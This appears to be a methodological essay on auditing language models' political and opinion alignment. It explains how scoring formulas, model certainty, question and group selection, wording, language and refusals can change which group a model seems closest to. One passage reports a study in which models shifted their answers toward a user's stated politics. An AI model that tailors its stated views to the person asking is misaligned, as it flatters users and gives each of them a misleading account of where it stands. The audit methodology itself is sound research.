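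Unlike an even spread, near-certain answers give some indication of which side a model is on, but they omit the disagreement within that side. Santurkar and colleagues point out that an audit comparing only the most common answers would find text-davinci-003 highly representative of Democrats. Yet the model would be no closer to a Democrat who disapproved of Biden than to a Republican who also disapproved of him.

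Near-certainty also lowers a model's scores with groups that broadly agree with it. Suppose 60% of a group answer yes to a yes/no question. A model that always says yes scores 0.6 with this group, while one that gives each answer a 50% probability scores 0.9. Always giving the majority's answer beats an even split only if the majority is over 75%. This must be part of why base models scored higher than text-davinci-003 with nearly every group. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they represented people's views better.

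A change in certainty can even change which group is closest, without any change in the answer that the model prefers. In this example, 90% of liberals, 60% of moderates and 30% of conservatives answer yes:

| Model's probability for yes | Score with liberals | Score with moderates | Score with conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

At 60%, moderates are closest and liberals and conservatives are equally far away, which is roughly the pattern that Santurkar and colleagues found in the base model davinci. At 99%, liberals are closest, followed by moderates and then conservatives, as they found for text-davinci-003. Yes is the more likely answer in both versions, however. Post-training that only made a model more certain could therefore change its closest group from moderates to liberals if the model already leaned slightly towards answers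 that liberals favour, or move it towards conservatives if it leaned the other way.

I don't know how much of the shift in OpenAI's models arose this way. OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from a different base model than davinci, so the two differ in more than certainty. An auditor with access to a base model and its post-trained version could find out by artificially sharpening the base model's probabilities and scoring it again. If the closest group changed as it did after post-training, we would not need to assume that post-training had taught the model new opinions.

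### Two measures, two rankings

The choice of distance can change the ranking too, because OpinionQA's formula counts steps along the scale and the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. In both pairs below, the two measures disagree about which group is closer to the model:

| Model's answers | Group's answers | OpinionQA score | Jensen-Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on each of four options | 100% on option 2 | 0.667 | 0.26 |
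| 25% on each of four options | 70%, 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.650 | 0.57 |
| 100% on option 2 | 60% on option 2, 40% on option 4 | 0.733 | 0.51 |
| 100% on option 2 | 50% on option 1, 50% on option 2 | 0.833 | 0.44 |

In the first pair, the unanimous group has an entropy of 0, but it is slightly closer to the model under OpinionQA's formula because its members all chose option 2, which is near the middle of the scale. So even when a model's answers are spread equally across the options, the closest group under this formula is not always the one with the highest entropy. In the second pair, more members of the first group give the model's answer, but the rest of that group choose answers further from it.

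Neither measure is right for every question. It makes sense to count steps between "a great deal" and "not at all", but not between marital statuses. For the census data, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a measure that ignores order, since most of the questions have unordered answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both distances for OpinionQA's questions, and a composite that weights them equally. Publishing both is useful because the composite alone would hide the cases where they give conflicting results.

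*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares models with people making business decisions, takes a more informative approach. It separates the gap between a model and a group into a difference in average answer and a difference in spread. The even model at the start has an average answer of 2.5, while group C averages 3.0 and group D 2.0. A group split equally between options 2 and 3 also averages 2.5 but is less spread out than the model. All three groups score 0.833, but reporting average and spread separately would show that one leans towards opposition, one leans towards support and one is clustered in the middle.

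### How the answer comes out of the model

All these scores also depend on how the auditor gets an opinion distribution from the model. OpinionQA's method discards any probability on words other than the option letters, which was a large part of the total for some of the models Santurkar and colleagues tested. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the letter a post-trained model rates most probable often differs from the answer it then writes.

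Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* how misleading these probabilities can be. They told models to simulate a coin with a given probability of heads. The probabilities that the models assigned to "H" and "T" were often far from what the prompt specified. The models did much better when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

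The researchers then used the same three methods with opinion surveys and a survey about books. The prompts named a group to simulate, and some also gave the group's answers to five similar questions. The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match:

| How GPT-4's answers were obtained | Average error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the option letters | 0.550 |
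| The same probabilities, made less extreme | 0.273 |
| A written sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| For comparison: an even spread over the options | 0.363 |

GPT-4's letter probabilities estimated a group's answers less accurately than a guess that ignores both the question and the group. The percentages it stated were much more accurate than that guess. On the two surveys where Meister and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to estimate a group's answers, GPT-4's stated percentages were somewhat more accurate than the crowdworkers' estimates (an error of 0.204 against 0.250). Letter probabilities therefore understated how well the model could report the spread of opinion in a group.

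However, a model that can report a group's opinions may not answer in line with them. It might correctly state that 60% of Democrats support a policy and still answer in favor of it every time a user asks for an opinion. Stated percentages are the better test of what a model has learned about public opinion, but repeated written answers are closer to what users see, because a user who asks once gets one answer rather than a distribution.

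Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared these methods without assigning a persona, using OpinionQA's score on three surveys. They either asked a model the same question five times or had it state percentages for all the options. Across their five main models, the average score was 0.640 with repeated answers and 0.801 with percentages. Part of this difference is due to the small sample, since five answers can't closely reproduce a group's distribution. But the difference is still much larger than the 0.060 gap between liberals and the very conservative for text-davinci-003.

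The method also changed which model looked most representative. Switching from repeated answers to stated percentages moved the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B from first to last among the five models, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B from last to second. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that how accurately models predict individual people's survey answers also varies strongly with the method of getting the answer. Neither finding is a ranking of groups, and a method that raised every group's score equally would leave the closest group unchanged. But the methods differ in how certain they make a model appear, and in the example with liberals and moderates, a difference in certainty was enough to change the closest group.

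## How the choice of questions and groups changes the result

An auditor who has settled on a scoring method still has to choose a survey and decide which groups to compare. These choices matter most when the leading groups score almost the same, as they did for many of the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested. Their scores for the five ideological groups put these two in front:

| Model | Closest group | Second closest | Lead |
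|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | Moderate, 0.810 | Very conservative, 0.805 | 0.005 |
| j1-jumbo | Moderate, 0.814 | Very conservative, 0.797 | 0.017 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Moderate, 0.804 | Liberal, 0.788 | 0.016 |
| ada | Moderate, 0.822 | Very conservative, 0.811 | 0.011 |
| davinci | Moderate, 0.792 | Liberal, 0.774 | 0.018 |
| text-ada-001 | Conservative, 0.707 | Moderate, 0.706 | 0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | Moderate, 0.716 | Liberal, 0.715 | 0.001 |
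| text-davinci-002 | Liberal, 0.767 | Moderate, 0.763 | 0.004 |
| text-davinci-003 | Liberal, 0.721 | Very liberal, 0.711 | 0.010 |

On a question with four options, a lead of 0.001 would disappear if three in every thousand members of the second-closest group moved one step towards the model's answers. For text-davinci-003, the liberals' lead of 0.016 over moderates would disappear if about five in every hundred moderates did the same. Three of the four base models were closest to moderates but closer to very conservative people than to conservatives, an order that a position on a left-right scale can't easily explain.

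### Would other questions give the same winner?

A reader needs an uncertainty interval to judge whether a lead is meaningful. An auditor can get one by drawing respondents at random from the original sample, allowing repeats, and recalculating the lead. After a thousand such draws, the interval is the middle 95% of the results. The lead needs its own interval because an unusual answer from the model tends to lower both groups' scores at once, so the groups' separate intervals can overlap a good deal even if one group is ahead in nearly every draw.

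Resampling respondents shows whether other people answering the same questions would have produced the same winner. Pew's 15 polls each had about 2,500 to 10,000 respondents, so for large groups the winner would usually stay the same. But readers take "closest to liberals" as a statement about political opinion in general, and Pew could have asked thousands of other questions. The auditor therefore has to resample the questions too. In their European audit, Wightman and colleagues resampled respondents and model replies but not questions, so it doesn't show whether their ranking would hold with a different questionnaire.

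Resampling questions one at a time would still make the interval too narrow, because survey questions come in related batches. Pew often asks the same thing about a list of items, and Santurkar and colleagues turned each item into a separate question. Their set has 73 questions about guns and four about abortion. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference between two groups' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.08. If all 1,498 questions were independent, the standard error of the lead (the typical size of its error) would be 0.002, and j1-grande's lead of 0.005 would look real. If the questions carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard error would be 0.008. Chance could then easily explain j1-grande's lead, and text-davinci-003's lead of 0.016 would be borderline. Resampling whole batches accounts for the relationships between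 questions.

A few questions can also account for most of an effect. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, told two small models about a respondent's age, religion, income and other traits. This hardly changed the models' answers to most of the 31 survey questions, but it badly distorted a few. The study tested answers given on behalf of a described person rather than default answers, but in either case an average over questions can hide large effects on a few of them.

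The choice of questions strongly affects the results for current models. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel put 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most. An auditor could therefore get a stronger result by using only the divisive questions, or the opposite result by using only the questions on which a model is closer to Republicans, of which there are more than 500 for each model.

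Some questionnaires have more statements that lean one way than the other. The Political Compass, a popular online test, places people on an economic and a social axis according to whether they agree with 62 statements. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements that lean right and 20 that lean left. Someone who tends to agree with whatever they read would land about 0.26 to the right of centre on a scale from −2 to 2. All six models still scored on the left, so this imbalance can't explain their result.

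A scale also may not measure what its name suggests. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar tests. The economic scales agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. But the Compass's social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, had almost no correlation (0.03) with another test's scale for authority, and a correlation of 0.72 with that test's scale for cultural progressivism. A model may therefore score as strongly libertarian on the Compass because it gives progressive answers about culture.

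### How often the overall winner wins

Santurkar and colleagues used a consistency score to measure how much the closest group depends on the topic. They sorted the questions into 23 topics. For each trait, such as age or income, they found the group closest to the model on average, weighting all topics equally, and calculated the share of topics on which that group was also the closest. The consistency score is the average of these shares across traits. It ranged from 0.388 for text-ada-001 to 0.622 for ada, and text-davinci-003 scored 0.575.

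Some matches would occur by chance. If five groups are equally likely to be closest on any topic, a group named in advance will be closest on about one topic in five. The 12 traits in the audit each divide people into two to twelve groups, and the same calculation averaged over all the traits gives 0.24. But the audit uses the same 23 topics to identify the overall closest group, so a group that was closest on several of them by chance is more likely to be chosen. If scores varied independently across groups and topics, this would add roughly 0.07, so chance would give about 0.31. Text-ada-001's 0.388 is not far above that, whereas most of the other models scored much higher.

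However, a model can score above chance on consistency without having any opinions. The most consistent model, ada, was also the smallest of the nine. A model whose answers are evenly spread will be closest to the most divided group, so it will look consistent if that is the same group on topic after topic. This may be why the base models scored between 0.562 and 0.622, while three of OpenAI's four post-trained models scored lower. The explanation fits text-davinci-003 less well, because its answers are nearly certain.

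The best-known exception is religion, on which text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives despite being closest to liberals overall. Only about a dozen questions cover religion. With the standard deviation assumed above, the standard error for a dozen independent questions would be 0.023, which is larger than any overall lead in the table. The exception may well be real, but it needs testing on more questions about religion. The consistency score gives the dozen religion questions as much weight as the 198 about news, social media and privacy.

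An invented example shows what one such topic can do to the overall result. A model has these closeness scores on four topics with equal numbers of questions:

| Topic | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.690 |
| Immigration | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.660 |
| Science | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| Average of these three | 0.743 | 0.727 | 0.687 |
| Religion | 0.640 | 0.720 | 0.750 |
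| Average of all four | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.703 |

With three topics, liberals are the closest group on every topic and overall. Adding religion as a fourth topic makes moderates the closest group overall, even though they aren't the closest on any single topic. The model's consistency score is therefore 0, although its answers on the first three topics haven't changed.

Suppose the auditor also splits the liberals into two equal halves, religious and secular, who score 0.740 and 0.695. Religious liberals become the closest group, even though neither the survey nor anyone's answers have changed this time.

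### Which groups are in the comparison

OpinionQA has a real case of this. Pew asks people whether they consider themselves a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else. An auditor could reasonably compare only the two parties, add independents, or use all four answers. Santurkar and colleagues' scores for the nine models give a different picture each time:

| Groups compared | Closest group |
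|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | Democrats for six models, Republicans for three |
| The same, plus independents | Independents for seven, Democrats for one, a tie between the two for one |
| The same, plus "something else" | "Something else" for eight, Democrats for one |

Text-davinci-002 was closest to liberals when people were grouped by ideology, but when they were grouped by party, it was closest to those who called themselves "something else". Few people would say that a model imposes that group's values. The group may be the closest match because its members have little in common, which would spread their answers widely. Only text-davinci-003 was closest to Democrats in all three comparisons.

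Under OpinionQA's formula, a mixed group can score higher than any of its parts. If a model gives yes and no a probability of 50% each, a group whose members all say yes scores 0.5, and so does a group whose members all say no. Two such groups of equal size score 1 when combined, because half of the combined group says yes. A broad category such as "Protestant" can therefore score higher because its members disagree, even if the model is not close to any of the churches within it. If the auditor instead scores each person and averages the scores, as Wightman and colleagues did, a group's score always lies between the lowest and highest scores of its parts, however finely the auditor divides the group.

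Groups whose answers fall near the middle of the scale also have an advantage. Suppose three groups are each unanimous on a five-point scale, the first always answering 2, the second 3 and the third 4. A model that picks a number from 1 to 5 at random would score 0.70 on average with the middle group and 0.65 with the other two. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a similar problem with countries. The models' cultural scores for different countries were all close together, near the middle of almost every scale, so countries with average values would look well represented even if the models had no information about them. The researchers therefore adjusted their measure for this pull towards the global average.

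Small groups are at a disadvantage with models that spread their answers evenly, as the groups with few annotators were in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues. A group that makes up 1% of the population contributes about 25 people to a poll of 2,500. If the whole group and the model are both evenly split on a yes/no question, the model would score about 0.92 on average instead of 1, because a sample that small is rarely split evenly. This sampling error also makes a small group's scores vary more from topic to topic.

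The groups also overlap. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals, Democrats, postgraduates, agnostics and people earning $100,000 or more, but many people belong to several of these groups, so the five results aren't independent. Suppose every graduate has a closeness score of 0.75 and everyone else 0.70, whatever they earn. If 60% of high earners and 20% of low earners have degrees, high earners will average 0.73 and low earners 0.71. An audit by income alone would show a gap between rich and poor that comes entirely from education. Separating the effects of income and education requires comparing people with the same education but different incomes.

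With nine models and 12 traits, an auditor has 108 closest groups to report, or nearly 2,500 if they report one for every topic. If 5% of those topic-level results passed a significance test by chance, more than 100 would be spurious. The highest of several noisy scores is also likely to be an overestimate. A simple safeguard is to find the closest group using half of the question batches and measure its lead on the other half. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recommend that auditors register their plans before they run a study, as many social scientists do.

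### Wording and format

Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the collection of Durmus and colleagues. They varied whether the scale ran up or down and whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between 15 countries. One step on a four-point scale is 0.333, so about a third of the answers moving one step in the same direction would produce a shift of that size. Such a shift could easily change a ranking of countries by closeness to the model.

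They also had the models choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1) but almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015). A format change can therefore overturn one result and leave another unchanged, so the auditor has to check each result separately.

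The answer options also matter. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues later got a similar ranking when they offered four options that each favoured one country or the other. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. A ranking that appears only when the model can't express indifference is poor evidence that the model holds that ranking as a value. The forced choices aren't meaningless, though, since a user could also demand a choice.

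Khan and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers on some cultural dimensions predict its answers on others. They had models answer a survey on behalf of 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores on six dimensions. When they used only one or two of the dimensions, the groupings matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of real survey data from those countries, so this is a limit of short surveys, not of language models in particular.

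Sakhawat and colleagues found much more stable results. They gave seven models the three political tests with ten introductions that were worded differently but meant the same thing. Differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in the reported scores, and differences between introductions accounted for less than 2%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sakhawat and colleagues did not reword the test statements, and they looked at scores for whole questionnaires, in which a change on one item can cancel a change on another. The percentages also depend on which models they chose, since a more varied set would make the effect of wording look smaller. Their result is good evidence that rephrasing the introduction won't move a model from one side of the political map to the other, but it provides little evidence about a gap of 0.005 between two groups.

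### The language and the person asking

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, compares GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3 on 260 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question 300 times in English, in simplified Chinese and in traditional Chinese, using the survey's own translations. The answers clustered more by language than by model, with English separate from both forms of Chinese. On most questions, though, a model's answers were nearly the same in all three versions, so a minority of questions must account for much of the separation. The simplified Chinese version lacked some sensitive questions, which the survey had not asked in mainland China.

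An audit in one language therefore can't show how a model answers in others. When a model's answers change with the language, they don't necessarily move closer to those of the people who speak it. Durmus and colleagues found this with Russian. Han and Liu likewise found that, on a common scale, their models' positions differed from those of the human respondents in every language.

A user's stated politics can have a much larger effect. Törnberg and Schimmel took the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties and put one sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without this sentence, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user was a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%, and every model was closer to Republicans on most questions. When the user was a progressive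 Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. Introducing the user as an academic auditing language models barely changed the answers.

The researchers read this as accommodation to the person asking. The sentence might also work as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and they accept that this probably explains some of the effect. They argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because the models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak evidence because it comes from six models and the shift is calculated from the starting position, which can produce such a correlation by itself.

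The default result applies only to some users. On the 30 most partisan questions, a student doing civics homework got almost the same answers as an unidentified user. Answers to an "ordinary American" and a retiree were further from those of Democrats by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while answers to the conservative Republican were further by 0.47. A model that changes its answers so much for a self-declared conservative is hardly imposing Democratic opinions on that person, but a conservative who asks without stating their politics would still get the default answer.

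### Which findings hold up

The most robust finding is that, when users don't state their politics, post-trained models tend to answer more like Democrats than like Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel found this using Pew's polls, and the models also leaned left on the Political Compass and on a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types. *IssueBench* (2025) found the same tendency in a task closer to everyday use, helping people write about political issues. The models were closer to Democratic voters on 17 of 20 issues. The researchers stress that the result is based only on those 20 issues, and the voters' positions came from volunteers on a website, not from a representative sample.

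The tendency has exceptions, even among models from the same company. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, asked 43 models from 2023 and 2024 about elections, immigration, abortion and which party handles various issues better. They scored each model from −1 (always Republican) to 1 (always Democratic), and reduced the score if its answers varied when they repeated a question. Of the 41 models with a score, 12 scored below zero. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.80, while Google's Gemma 2 27B had the lowest score, −0.39. The paper's labels slightly exaggerate the tilt, because they count a score of exactly zero as "center-left".

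Peng and colleagues also asked about five topics that they considered less partisan, including discrimination, foreign policy and climate change. Climate change is a questionable choice, since Santurkar and colleagues used it as an example of a wide gap between the parties. Peng and colleagues measured how much concern or knowledge 34 models showed on these topics, and sorted the models into four clusters. Most of the center-right models were in a cluster that showed little concern about global issues. But the cluster most concerned about discrimination contained both center-left and center-right models, so a model's answers on abortion and immigration did not reliably predict its answers on discrimination.

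## Why hedging and refusals can make a model look moderate

A model that never takes a side will still have a closest group. Imagine a question with a five-point scale, from 1 for "strongly oppose" to 5 for "strongly support", and a model that always answers 3. Three groups answer the same question:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Average distance from the model | Score from individual answers | Score from means |
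|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group F | 5% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 3 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Group G | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Group H | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Members of F are 0.6 points from the model on average, because half of them give its answer, 40% are one point away and 10% are two points away. Everyone in G is two points away. Yet F and G both have a mean of 3, so an auditor who compares means would find that the model matches both groups perfectly. The two methods can also rank groups differently. H is closer to the model than G by individual answers, but further away by means.

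Nobody in G holds a view close to 3. OpinionQA's formula avoids this mistake because, when a model has a single answer, it gives the same score as a calculation from individual answers. Studies that place models on a left-right scale are more prone to it, since a position on such a scale is a kind of average over many questions.

A model that stays at the midpoint is also never very far from anyone. On a five-point scale, it scores at least 0.5 with every person, whereas a model that answers 5 scores 0 with people who answer 1. This may have helped some models in the European audit. Wightman and colleagues report that Mistral Large tends to answer in the middle, as does a Claude model, which they name as Opus 4.7 in the main text and Opus 4.6 in the appendix. These three models had the highest overall scores of the ten.

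Wightman and colleagues tested how much hedging alone could explain by scoring an imaginary model that always answers at the exact centre of the scale. Some groups were closer to it than others simply because their members avoid the ends of the scale. The researchers conclude that this effect can't account for their main findings, though it may contribute to some groups' scores.

### Three ways to be moderate

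Voters can look moderate because they have no opinions, hold centrist opinions, or hold strong opinions that offset one another. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from political science.

Three people answer ten questions on the five-point scale, where 5 is always the most conservative answer. The first has never thought about any of the issues and ticks 3 every time to get through the survey. The second has thought about them all and wants a policy halfway between the parties' positions on each, so she also ticks 3 every time. The third answers 1 on guns, healthcare and three other issues, and 5 on abortion, policing and the rest. All three average 3. A model that always answers 3 matches the first two people on every question and is always two points away from the third. It is impossible to tell from the answers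 whether the model is more like the person with no opinions or the convinced centrist.

Political scientists disagree about which kind of moderate is most common. According to Aldahoul and colleagues, one study concluded that most apparent moderates hold centrist positions on individual issues. A reply argued that this result was an artifact of the study's statistical model, and that most American voters are better described as holding a mix of strong opinions that offset each other.

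Many surveys only let people support or oppose a policy, which makes it hard to tell whether moderates hold centrist views or a mix of strong ones. A centrist who likes modest proposals from both parties may give the same answers as someone with strong views on both sides. An audit's finding that a model is "closest to moderates" means little until we know which kind of moderate is more common. If most of them hold strong opinions that offset each other, a model that always takes the middle position doesn't resemble them much.

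### Models among legislators, judges and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues put 43 models on the same scales as American politicians, judges and voters. The version of the paper they revised in 2026 includes recent models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran three exercises:

| Exercise | Questions | Answers on offer | Where the models landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 1,221 votes on legislation since 2007 | Yay, nay or abstain | Mostly between the parties on the main left-right dimension, but more liberal than most Democrats on civil rights |
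| Supreme Court | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | One side, the other or neither | To the left of moderate conservatives such as Chief Justice Roberts, with some near the centre |
| Voters | 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 people | Support or oppose | All on the Democratic side, some well beyond the average strong Democrat |

All of these methods infer positions from patterns of agreement. In the Congress exercise, for example, members who often vote the same way appear close together on the map, and a model appears near the members whose votes its answers resemble.

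Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the models look moderate because their strongly partisan positions on different issues offset each other. Mistral Large, for instance, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Of the eight models they plotted by issue, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate.

On the voter survey, however, few strongly conservative positions offset the strongly liberal ones. Across all models and issues, roughly half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models did not look moderate on this survey, so there was little moderation to explain by offsetting opinions.

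The paper's main measure of inconsistency can't settle the matter either. The researchers coded every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, then took the variance of each respondent's answers. Because the square of each answer is 1, the variance is always

variance = 1 − (average answer)²

so it depends only on the proportion of answers that are conservative. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers fall on one side, and 0.79 means that about 73% do. This confirms that the models' answers were about as one-sided as a strong partisan's. It provides no information about how strongly a respondent feels, and so can't separate a centrist from someone with strong views in both directions.

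The models' votes on bills and court cases were more mixed. Aldahoul and colleagues describe them as split about evenly between the typical Republican vote and the typical Democratic one. This description fits the court cases much better than the bills. If every vote counts as +1 or −1, the median variance of 0.99 for court cases corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45, and the median of 0.66 for bills corresponds to about 79 to 21.

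They say the scatter arises because the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. A model that can't tell will vote sometimes with one party and sometimes with the other, and end up in the middle. Such a model is closer to having no opinion than to holding strong opinions that offset each other.

The available answers may also have affected how moderate the models looked. Models could abstain on a bill or choose neither side in a court case, but the voter survey asked for "support" or "oppose" in a single word. They looked more moderate in the two exercises that let them decline. The paper's chart of ideological positions omits eight of the 40 models in the Supreme Court exercise because they answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases. The exercises also differed in subject matter, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference came from the available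 answers.

Even the models' ranking from liberal to conservative changed between exercises. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in the Congress exercise and among the most liberal in the voter survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE shifted in the opposite direction. A model's position in either exercise is therefore not a reliable measure of its politics in general.

### What playing a role does to hedging

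The prompts told each model to pretend to be a member of Congress, a justice or a voter, so these results are not default answers. To check how much the role mattered, Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the voter questions without it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The answers with and without the role had an average kappa of about 0.7. When the prompt told models to answer "as an LLM", several refused to take positions, and those that still answered most questions had an average kappa above 0.6.

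This is decent evidence that pretending to be a voter did not create the liberal lean. But the averages cover only the 33 models that took a stance on at least half of the questions under every wording. The other ten include the models most likely to hedge, which may have a measurable political position only when given a role.

### The same overall lean for different reasons

Aldahoul and colleagues, who also tested whether models persuade voters, compared models on questions that people ask in ordinary use. They collected 1,019 political conversations that users had held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and put the users' questions to five other models. Three further language models then judged whether each response was conservative, neutral or liberal, and the majority verdict counted. In the 883 conversations with valid verdicts from all three judges, the results were as follows. The last column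 is the number of liberal responses as a share of all responses that took a side:

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative | Liberal share of responses that took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 points | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 points | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 points | 80% |
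| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 points | 86% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 points | 88% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 points | 83% |

The original GPT responses and Grok's have almost the same overall lean. The GPT models took a side in only about a fifth of their responses, so they look moderate mainly because they stayed neutral. Grok took a side in about a third, with more liberal and more conservative responses than the GPT models, and it looks moderate because these partly offset each other.

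However, the judges classified 59.4% of Grok's responses to prompts about alternative histories of Nazi Germany as conservative. These make up about a third of all the conservative responses Grok gave, and they are poor evidence of how it would answer a question about taxes or policing.

Neutral responses also make a lean look smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overall lean of 14.8 points, compared with 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. Yet when Claude did take a side, it was slightly more likely than Mistral to take the liberal one. An auditor who reports only the overall lean can't distinguish a model that rarely takes a side from one that takes both sides about equally often. These figures depend on which responses the judges considered neutral, and the judges agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.38).

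### How audits score a non-answer

Many of Pew's questions end with an option that doesn't fit on a scale. One asks whether men or women in top business positions are better at working out compromises, and the last substantive option is "No difference". OpinionQA's rule would put this option at the average position of the other two, "Men are better" and "Women are better".

A model that always answers "No difference" is then equally far from everyone who picked one of the sexes, at half the largest possible distance. If the auditor divides by that largest distance, the model scores 0.5 with those people and 1 with people who also answered "No difference". It would score 0.8 with a group in which 60% chose "No difference" and 0.6 with one in which 20% did, regardless of whether the remaining members favoured men or women. The model is therefore closest to the group that picks "No difference"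 most often.

Sometimes that is a sensible result, since people who answer "No difference" here may firmly believe that the sexes are equal. But other Pew questions, including one about private drones near crime scenes, end with "It depends". Someone who picks that option may have a detailed view about when to allow drones, or no view at all. A rule that places all such options at the average position treats a belief in equality, a conditional opinion and a lack of opinion as the same kind of answer.

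OpinionQA leaves refusals out of the closeness score. Santurkar and colleagues compared them separately and found that models rarely refused, with rates as low as 1–2% for post-trained models. They had expected more refusals, since developers encourage these models not to take a stance on contentious issues. The low rates may be partly due to the method, which counts only the option letters and so misses the probability that a model gives to the first word of a written refusal.

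At least some models refuse far more often when they reply in words. In the European audit, the rate of refusals and invalid replies ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also varied between models from the same company, from 4.6% for GPT-5.5 to 12.2% for GPT-5.2.

Leaving out the eight questions that at least one model always declined compares all the models on the same questions, but it means one model's refusals can remove a question for the other nine. Most of the eight are about controversial topics or specific institutions, so they are not a random selection. They include questions about where respondents place themselves between left and right, and how often they think women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Dropping the eight lowered the overall scores of the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models by about 0.02 to 0.03 and hardly changed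 those of the Claude models.

The pattern across groups held when Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' replies, but they drew only on questions kept after the original cut. The test doesn't show how the eight excluded questions would have affected the pattern.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that religious people may have scored lower because the survey asks about gender equality and gay rights, topics on which most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. If so, the refusals made the gap between the models and religious respondents look smaller, because they removed questions on which the two would have disagreed most.

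### How selective refusal can change the closest group

A hypothetical audit shows how this can change which group the model appears closest to. Eighty of its 100 questions are about everyday matters, on which the model scores 0.70 with liberals, 0.72 with moderates and 0.68 with conservatives. The other 20 are about sex and race. If the model answered them, it would score 0.85 with liberals, 0.70 with moderates and 0.50 with conservatives on those questions.

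| What happens with the 20 questions | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers them | 0.730 | 0.716 | 0.644 |
| The model refuses, and the auditor drops them | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.680 |
| The model refuses, and the auditor counts each refusal as a middle answer | 0.670 | 0.716 | 0.654 |

The third row assumes that middle answers would score 0.55 with liberals and conservatives and 0.70 with moderates. The model answers the same 80 questions the same way in every row. Liberals are closest if it also answers the other 20, and moderates are closest if it refuses them, however the auditor handles the refusals.

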